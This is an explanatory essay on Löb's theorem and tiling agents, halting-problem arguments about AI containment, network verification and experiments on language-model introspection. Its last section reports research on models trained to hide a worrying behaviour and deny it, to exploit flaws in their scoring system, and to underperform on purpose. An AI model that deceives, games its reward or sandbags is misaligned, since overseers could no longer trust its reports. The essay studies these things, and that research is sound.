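The second incompleteness theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency, provided it has enough arithmetic to reason in general terms about its own proofs. T can then prove that if T is consistent, G has no proof. If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G.

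Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak to meet the theorems' conditions, and a program can determine whether any sentence in it is true. The theorems also limit only what T itself can prove. A stronger system can often prove what T can't, including T's consistency.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people cannot be machines, because a person can see that G is true and the machine cannot prove it. But a person can see only that if T is consistent, then G is true, and T proves that too. If T were a full description of someone's own reasoning, that person would have no special way to see that T was consistent.

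### Löb's theorem

□P means "T proves P", where T is a formal system. To show that its own proofs are reliable, T would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P.

The argument needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) groups together as the Löb conditions:

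- Necessitation: if T proves P, then T proves □P.
- Axiom K: T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
- Axiom 4: T proves □P → □□P.

Gödel's substitution method also supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P. Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → P), because of how L was built.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → P), by necessitation and axiom K.
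3. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by axiom K again.
4. T proves □L → □P, because □L implies □□L by axiom 4.
5. T proves □L → P, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the formula in step 5.
7. T proves □L, by necessitation, and therefore P, by step 5.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

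### An agent that cannot approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff refined at Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshops, considers agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, producing a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem obstructs the most straightforward way to formalise such agents.

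Consider an assistant that sends a reply b only if T proves Honest(b), a formula meaning that b doesn't deceive the user. The assistant can build a faster successor that uses the same proof system and follows the same rule. It would like to prove that whatever the successor sends will be honest. From the successor's program it can prove

if the successor sends b, then □Honest(b)

but what it needs is

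if the successor sends b, then Honest(b)

An AI that reasons in T needs □Honest(b) → Honest(b) for every reply b its successor might send, so that it can move from "T proves that b is honest" to "b is honest". By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for replies it can already prove honest. If T proved the implication for all replies, T would also prove that all replies are honest, including "this contract has no cancellation fee" when the contract has one.

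The assistant has no such trouble with a reply it can examine, since it can find or check the proof of Honest(b) and draw the conclusion itself. The trouble comes from approving the successor's replies in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws a similar distinction between accepting another agent's judgement about one action and giving that agent general permission to act, which requires affirming every judgement it might make. The paper also points out that an agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning even before it modifies itself. The problem would therefore remain even if the successor were an exact copy of the assistant.

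One workaround is to give the original assistant a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents with systems weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than the one before. A designer could start with a system strong enough for a million generations, which may be enough in practice, but the agents wouldn't preserve their own design. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power.

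Trust between generations of agents can lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. If it can prove that its successor will ensure this, it has no need to press the button today. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. A method for approving successors must therefore ensure that its approvals are correct, as well as avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

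### Replies that give up proof or certainty

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* keeps the logical approach but uses different logics. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and standard logics of belief assume that an agent doesn't believe contradictions. By Löb's argument, both kinds become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. It offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such repair has to give something up, because the steps above follow from the Löb conditions and the sentence L.

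*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of proof-based agents altogether. An agent must assume probabilities for what it might encounter and for how reliable its memory is before it can prove anything about its surroundings. Proofs built on those assumptions are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. This is a good objection to Honest(b), which depends on what a user already believes. It is weaker against proofs about a successor's program, because the agent can inspect that program as a mathematical object.

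If certainty is the problem, an agent might do better with probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz worked out a version called probabilistic reflection in 2013. They looked for a way of assigning a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P itself, such that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. An agent with these probabilities knows its own degrees of belief to any desired precision, though never exactly. Take a sentence D that is equivalent to "P(D) is less than 1/2". If P(D) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of D, and P(D) would be 1. If P(D) were above 1/2, it would be certain that D is false, and P(D) would be 0. The only possibility left is that P(D) is exactly 1/2. The agent is sure that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not which side of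 1/2 it is on, and this small uncertainty prevents the contradiction.

They proved that such an assignment exists. It would let an agent trust its own judgement almost completely, which is more than a consistent proof system can do. But no program can compute the assignment, so the proof shows only that near-complete self-trust is logically possible.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one unit if the sentence turns out to be true. Each day, the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern that such a strategy could exploit therefore disappears from the prices in the long run. If a formal system T is consistent, the algorithm's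 probability that T has no proof of a contradiction below a given length approaches 1, even if a program raises that length very quickly from day to day. The algorithm can't prove that T is consistent, but these probabilities give it good grounds for acting as though T were. It also comes to trust its own future probabilities in a precise sense. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

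Neither result describes an agent that chooses its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he didn't show that such agents preserve their design. They sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Such an agent can approve a successor because it expects good results overall, without a proof that all the successor's conclusions are true.

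Engineers who build self-modifying programs have mostly dropped the requirement of proof. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* is named partly after an older proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system instead produces modified agents, scores them on tasks and keeps a growing archive of them. Löb's theorem doesn't restrict this method, but the scores cover only the tasks tested, so a successor that deceives users only in unusual situations could score well.

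### What the halting problem rules out

Arguments that alignment is impossible usually start from Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written one that could, called Halts. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program p as its input and uses Halts to predict whether p will stop when given its own text. If Halts predicts that p will stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts predicts that p will run forever, Contrary stops. When we give Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong in this case.

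Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. For example, no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program ever outputs a particular word. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which one can find out by running it for a thousand steps.

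Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal article 2021). They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R will harm humans when given input D. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if it finishes, carries out a harmful action. That program does harm exactly when the computation halts, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist for all programs and inputs. They conclude that containment is impossible, by which they mean blocking a superintelligent program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise.

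The theorem about Harm is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on confusing several different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can one method correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe? | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Can one method approve only safe programs, if it may also reject some safe ones? | Yes |
| Can anyone prove that a particular program is safe? | Often |
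| Can a fixed proof system establish the safety of every safe program? | No |

A containment method that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless would not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, because it would sometimes stop a harmless program. A cautious operator might still want it. The difficulty would be getting it to approve enough programs to be useful, and the halting problem has no bearing on how many useful programs it could approve.

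In the last row of the table, Gödel's results apply to individual programs. A program might search for a contradiction in T and do something harmful if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program is harmless, but T can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove it. So the claim that nothing can be proved about a program is rarely true unless it is limited to a particular proof system. Programmers also don't normally make safety depend on the consistency of mathematics.

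Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that engineers can restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They answer that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as its input. But a language that can express unanalysable programs can also express simple ones, and people have proved important properties of real software written in such languages. Being able to simulate any computation doesn't make a program's harmfulness undecidable either. The proof itself assumes that running an arbitrary computation is harmless because the computation has no access to the outside world, so a universal computer without that access is harmless on every input. Such a computer would be of little use, which is a serious but separate objection to isolating an AI system.

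They also use busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most marks possible for its size on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but mathematicians solved these cases by finding arguments suited to them.

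Other papers also mistake a limit on predicting all programs for a limit on predicting each one. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the halting problem that digital computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a program can easily establish that another program, which adds two numbers, will stop. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Any given method will fail to answer some questions about a powerful enough system, but it takes a further argument to show that whether the system will deceive its user is one of them.

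### Building systems that always stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI systems and recommend not building arbitrary ones. They represent the desired behaviour with a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. No verifier can determine for every AI system whether its outputs will always satisfy the judge. If one existed, someone could build a system that ran the verifier on its own code and then did the opposite of what the verifier predicted, much as Contrary does with Halts.

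An ordinary feed-forward network, in which each layer feeds into the next, can't do this, because it performs a fixed number of operations and stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could in principle run the network on all of them and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues also suggest an arrangement that takes less computation, in which the judge checks each output as it appears and replaces any that fails with a default output known to pass, so the system always satisfies its judge.

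The assistant's default reply might be "I can't help with that", which is at least not a lie when a user asks about cancellation fees. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and building a program that could recognise every deceptive reply would already solve most of the problem. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

The guarantee can also disappear when the network runs in a loop. A language model might never produce the end marker, so developers impose a maximum length. But an agent that keeps calling the model may still never stop, and a judge waiting for its final output may never get one. Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest keeping the final states few enough, perhaps 32, for human specialists to analyse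 each one.

Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable, though. For any program T′, we can write another that, given a number n, runs T′ for n steps and outputs "bad" if T′ has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. The new program always halts. Yet it outputs "bad" for some number exactly when T′ eventually halts, so no general method can tell whether such a program ever outputs "bad". Exhaustive checking works only if the length of the input is also limited. Melo and colleagues include such a limit in their network example, which depends on it as much as on the halting requirement. The journal version has a more ambitious title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but Melo and colleagues describe decidability as a starting point, not a solution to alignment.

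### What carries over to a trained network

The incompleteness theorems are about the set of sentences a formal system can prove. This set is closed under deduction, so if it contains P and P → Q, it also contains Q. A language model's statements don't form such a set. A model can assert P in one conversation and P → Q in another, then deny Q in a third. It can contradict itself without asserting everything, although in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. It can also print a theory's Gödel sentence, or the claim that the theory is consistent, as easily as any other text. Gödel's theorems therefore don't limit which sentences a language model can produce, but they give no reason to believe those sentences either.

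The incompleteness theorems apply to any fixed proof system that an AI model relies on. If an AI system acts only on theorems that a proof checker has accepted, the checker's logic can't prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that it is safe to delegate to a successor using the same logic. This would matter for an agent that had to prove its successors trustworthy forever, but much less for a company verifying one model before release, since people can use whatever proof system they already trust.

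One pass through a trained network is a finite computation on an input of limited length, so questions about it are decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Checking them one at a time is infeasible, so researchers need methods for reasoning about many inputs together.

### The cost of checking a network

Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017) is an influential method of this kind. It applies to networks of ReLUs, which are units that compute max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations.

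Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. This means that one can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but that a fast method for finding counterexamples in every network would also yield fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. One of those is 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". A network can encode this condition with a single ReLU:

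1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the result is 0 if a and c are false and b is true, and 1 in every other case. Two more ReLUs per variable can force its value to be 0 or 1, because

max(0, 1/4 − a) + max(0, a − 3/4)

equals 1/4 only at those two values when a lies between 0 and 1. Asking whether any input makes all the conditions come out as 1, and all these extra sums as 1/4, is therefore the same as solving the original puzzle.

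Like undecidability, NP-completeness concerns the whole class of problems, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Reluplex initially lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies step by step, splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, notes that many of these splits are unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLUs, which would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off cases, yet the method could establish useful properties. These networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but tiny compared with a language model.

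Until recently, there was also a conditional argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some puzzles with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Because the encoding above uses only a few units per variable and one per condition, a lower bound for 3-SAT carries over to networks. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

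2^(constant × n log log n / √(log n))

steps, an exponent that eventually grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Exponential lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, including those for verifying networks.

That doesn't make verification easy. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. It doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, for example, and it may not speed up verification of a network whose arithmetic has to be translated into logic. P versus NP remains open, so the NP-completeness result is unaffected.

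The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone checking an actual network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

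Even with faster verification, the assistant's developers would have no property to verify. Engineers could write requirements for the collision-avoidance networks as inequalities, such as a limit on one output score whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Nobody has comparable inequalities to identify replies that would deceive a user.

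## Self-models in trained networks

Nobody can yet write down a formal test for deceptive replies, so researchers might instead ask the assistant whether it is deceiving anyone. The answer is informative only if it depends on what happens inside the network. The assistant would need a self-model, meaning internal states that represent its own states or dispositions and affect what it does. Hofstadter's theory of the self describes such states specifically enough to suggest what researchers should look for.

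### The strange loop

Hofstadter introduced the theory in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and developed it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). It holds that one of the active symbols in a person's brain stands for that person. This symbol develops over years of observing what the person does, and it summarises the work of billions of neurons in a few high-level terms, such as "shy" or "good at chess". The summary also affects what the person does. People who think of themselves as shy may stay away from a party, which makes the summary more accurate. The neurons sustain the symbol, and the symbol influences what the neurons do next. Hofstadter calls this circle a strange loop and thinks the word "I" refers to it.

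One can check for such a structure without deciding whether it is a self. A system has it if some internal state represents the system as a whole, changing that state changes the lower-level activity, and that activity maintains or revises the state. A thermostat has feedback but no representation of itself. A company's database may include an entry for the company, but the entry doesn't affect how the database operates.

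Gödel's theorem doesn't show that brains or machines contain strange loops. In *Doug Hofstadter: Reflections on AI*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter says that he "made the analogy" between consciousness and Gödel's construction. In his analogy, a brain made of lifeless molecules is also a thinking being at a second level of description, just as Gödel's sentence about numbers is also about itself. But Gödel's sentence never changes and has no effect on the arithmetic it belongs to. Ordinary arithmetic contains many such sentences and has no self. The strange-loop theory therefore needs evidence from brains or machines.

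### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter learned to program as a teenager, when one typing error could ruin a program. He came to see artificial intelligence as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and he wondered why its words had no meaning when his own did. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world.

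By 2023 he thought that the words of systems like ChatGPT largely did this, although he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). He told Kim that if there is meaning, there are ideas, and if there are ideas, there is thinking and "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows where today's systems are on it. He sensed no "I" behind the recorded voice that takes prescription orders at a pharmacy, but GPT-4 seemed to him to have something more.

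The design surprised Hofstadter most. He had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He concluded that he had been naive, and that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed. The speed of progress terrified him, and still did two years later, when he told the science writer John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), that humanity was "collectively playing with fire". In about 1993 he wrote an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether our artificial successors would count as "us". He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was considering 2033.

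Hofstadter hasn't given up the theory, though. He told Horgan that the strange loop explains what "I" and consciousness are. This is hard to reconcile with his surprise at one-way networks, because a theory that identifies the self with a loop seems to rule out a self in a system without one.

### Where a language model has loops

A transformer has no loop within a single pass. Each layer feeds the next, so layer 10 can't use anything computed in layer 30. This is also true when layer 10 attends to earlier tokens. It can use the vectors those tokens had on reaching layer 10, but not what layer 30 later did to them.

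The loop closes outside the network, through the token that each pass adds to the text. The last layer's output can influence the first layer of the next pass only through this token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16 bits, whereas each vector inside a large model has thousands of numbers.

Each token a model writes carries little information, but over many tokens its text can act as a memory. A model that writes "17 × 4 = 68" on the way to an answer can use the 68 in every layer from then on. A self-description can work in the same way. If an assistant writes early in a conversation that it always points out fees, the sentence stays in its input and can make replies that mention fees more likely. Those replies then support the description. This resembles a strange loop, but the sentence needn't have been true when the assistant wrote it, and it would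 have much the same effect if the user had typed it.

The model also carries forward information that never appears in the text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". An internal state that represents a later word can therefore shape the words before it. Such a state is a plan in a useful sense, but it doesn't represent the model itself.

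An experiment with Claude Opus 4.1 comes closer to a self-model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at an earlier point, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was identical, so the difference must come from the stored activations. The model apparently compares the word with some trace of what it was about to say, and its report about itself depends on the result.

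### Three standards for a self-report

A self-report can be true without coming from self-knowledge. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model, but Lindsey points out that it could have learned to say this in training without inspecting its own architecture. He therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the report would have been different if the state it describes had been different.

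Grounding alone is a weak standard. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone who read the thermometer could have said the same. Song and colleagues reserve "introspection" for a process more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same computation or less, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since people know they are hungry without watching themselves eat.

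These standards matter because anything a model says about itself could be explained more simply as repetition of what people have written about AI. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, attribute the point to the philosopher Robert Long, who noted that training teaches language models to reproduce text, not to make accurate statements about themselves. The training text includes novels about conscious robots, technical articles about transformers and many people's descriptions of their feelings. A model could produce a moving account of its inner life from this material alone. To rule out this explanation, experimenters have to ask about something the model could not have learned from text.

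### Reports on trained dispositions

One way to test a model's self-knowledge is to train it to have a new disposition and then ask about it. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, among other behaviours, and found that the models could then describe their behaviour, for instance by saying "The code I write is insecure". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) cites this among the evidence for self-awareness. General writing about AI doesn't explain these descriptions well, since few texts say that chatbots write insecure code. But a programmer who read the model's output could have given the same description.

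In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about some product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose between pairs of products as each character would, but never told it the preferences in words. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weight each character gives to each of five product attributes.

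Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Three times as far into training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report the preferences accurately although nobody had trained it to do so. Smaller models also learned to make the choices, but in those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the choices.

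Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the cause. In models with inaccurate reports, the added weights that mattered most for choosing were around layer 49, and those that mattered most for reporting were around layer 38. In models with accurate reports, both were around layer 38. This makes sense because information flows one way through the network, so information stored at layer 49 can't affect layer 38. When the researchers trained only the early layers of a 14-billion-weight model, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all the layers. They also scored how similar the important weights were for the two tasks. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, so the score gives some indication of whether a report is grounded without anyone having to read it.

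This is good evidence of grounding, but not of a strange loop. The model describes a fictional character's tastes, and one stored preference seems to drive both the choices and the reports. In a strange loop, the model's representation of itself would also influence the choices. To test that, an experimenter would have to alter only the representation used in the report and see whether the choices changed too.

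### Detecting an inserted concept

The best-known experiments change a model's state directly. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when someone asked it about a word, subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as a vector for the concept. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, added the vector during some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

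The prompt was worded the same way in every trial, so repetition of training text cannot explain the difference. The vectors also did not make the model more likely to say yes in general, since they produced no extra yeses to unrelated questions. Lindsey counted only trials in which the model claimed detection before it used the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own reply. But many of the details that accompany a correct report, such as a claim that the thought feels intrusive, may be invented. The model failed in most trials. In one, after an injection of "ocean", it replied that "the ocean remains calm" and that it detected nothing.

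Later work suggests that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If it had some access to the content, one would expect its wrong guesses to resemble the right answer. At one setting, the injections also led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report that a different model had received one.

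Models may still have some access to content. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and later had the model pick it out from nine concepts. The answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 bits if the model always chose correctly and the concepts were equally likely.

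Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections as such, because in the original design "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. Even with a third option for attributing the anomaly to the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish injections from prompts. Singh and colleagues compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long, which could be right every time without representing anything about itself. They had no access to the Claude models, so their result weakens Lindsey's interpretation without refuting it.

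In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma3-27B that by default push the model towards answering "no" when asked whether a vector has been injected into its activations. Other features respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the first ones off. This mechanism is more than a single vector that makes "yes" more likely, but it still seems to detect disturbance in general. The version of Gemma without chatbot training claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, training on pairs of better and worse replies made the answers informative.

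Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used an easier test. They disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The finished base model, OLMo 3 32B, answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But a probe was already 98.3% accurate early in training, when the model's own answers were at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. The disturbance is easy to detect, so a model could learn to report it without having access to anything else about its own processing.

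The models in these experiments are well behind today's best, so the success rates are out of date. But the problems with the experimental designs would remain if a stronger model were tested.

### Does a model know more than an outsider?

The fairest test of privileged access is a competition. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first and compared the two on new tasks:

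| What the models had to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in to hints or doubts from the user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

More training data didn't close the gap in the first row. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%). Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs a short simulation of its own reply and identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models did no better than a simple guess when predicting properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

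A model may also predict itself well just because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. However, these models had not been trained in self-prediction, and Binder's models needed 30,000 examples.

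Song, Lederman and colleagues also found that models judged their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, no better than they judged another model's. Comşa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its own temperature from the result, and they were willing to call this introspection. But when Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it was. The test is rather harsh, because temperature acts on the probabilities after the last layer, so the network receives only the resulting tokens and never the setting.

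Some apparent successes turned out not to need internal access. In one design, a model learns from examples to predict a label that researchers computed from its own activations. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with a simple classifier that saw only the input words. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a benchmark on which frontier models have more information about their own behaviour than outsiders can infer. A review from November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. That seems right. The last row of the table is the most discouraging for alignment, because the outsider did at least as well as the model on the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is close to deception.

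### Consciousness

None of these experiments tests for consciousness. Lindsey explicitly leaves open whether AI systems have subjective experience. Binder and colleagues hope that introspective reports might one day help show whether a model can suffer, since such reports would not simply repeat the training data. On Hofstadter's theory, finding a strange loop in a system would go far toward showing that it is conscious, but many philosophers reject that theory, and nobody has yet shown that a language model contains a full strange loop.

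### When "I am not deceiving you" is evidence

A denial is evidence only to the extent that a deceptive assistant would be less likely to give it. Suppose that 10% of assistants of some kind deceive their users. The table gives two invented cases:

| | Honest assistants that deny deceiving | Deceptive assistants that deny deceiving | Chance of deception after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every assistant denies it | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |
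| Reports often depend on the real aim | 95% | 40% | 4.5% |

The last column is the share of all denials that come from deceptive assistants. In the second case it is (0.1 × 0.40) / (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.95). Asking is almost pointless in the first case, but in the second a denial roughly halves the risk that the assistant is deceptive, and an admission raises it to 57%.

Current assistants are probably closer to the first case. Developers train them to be honest, and the training text is full of assistants that say they are honest. Training can also suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, its detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. The information was already in the model, but the model's tendency to deny having thoughts had kept it out of the answer.

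Developers can try to move a model towards the second case. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of Llama 3.3 70B known quirks and trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, to make each copy describe its own quirk. They then added the adapter to 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour and deny it under questioning. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. Another model had been trained to show 52 behaviours that all exploited flaws in its scoring system. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never disclosed the aim behind them. The adapter also produces false confessions. With it, two models that underperformed on purpose said so in 33% of replies, but comparable models that didn't underperform on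 purpose also claimed to in 16% of replies.

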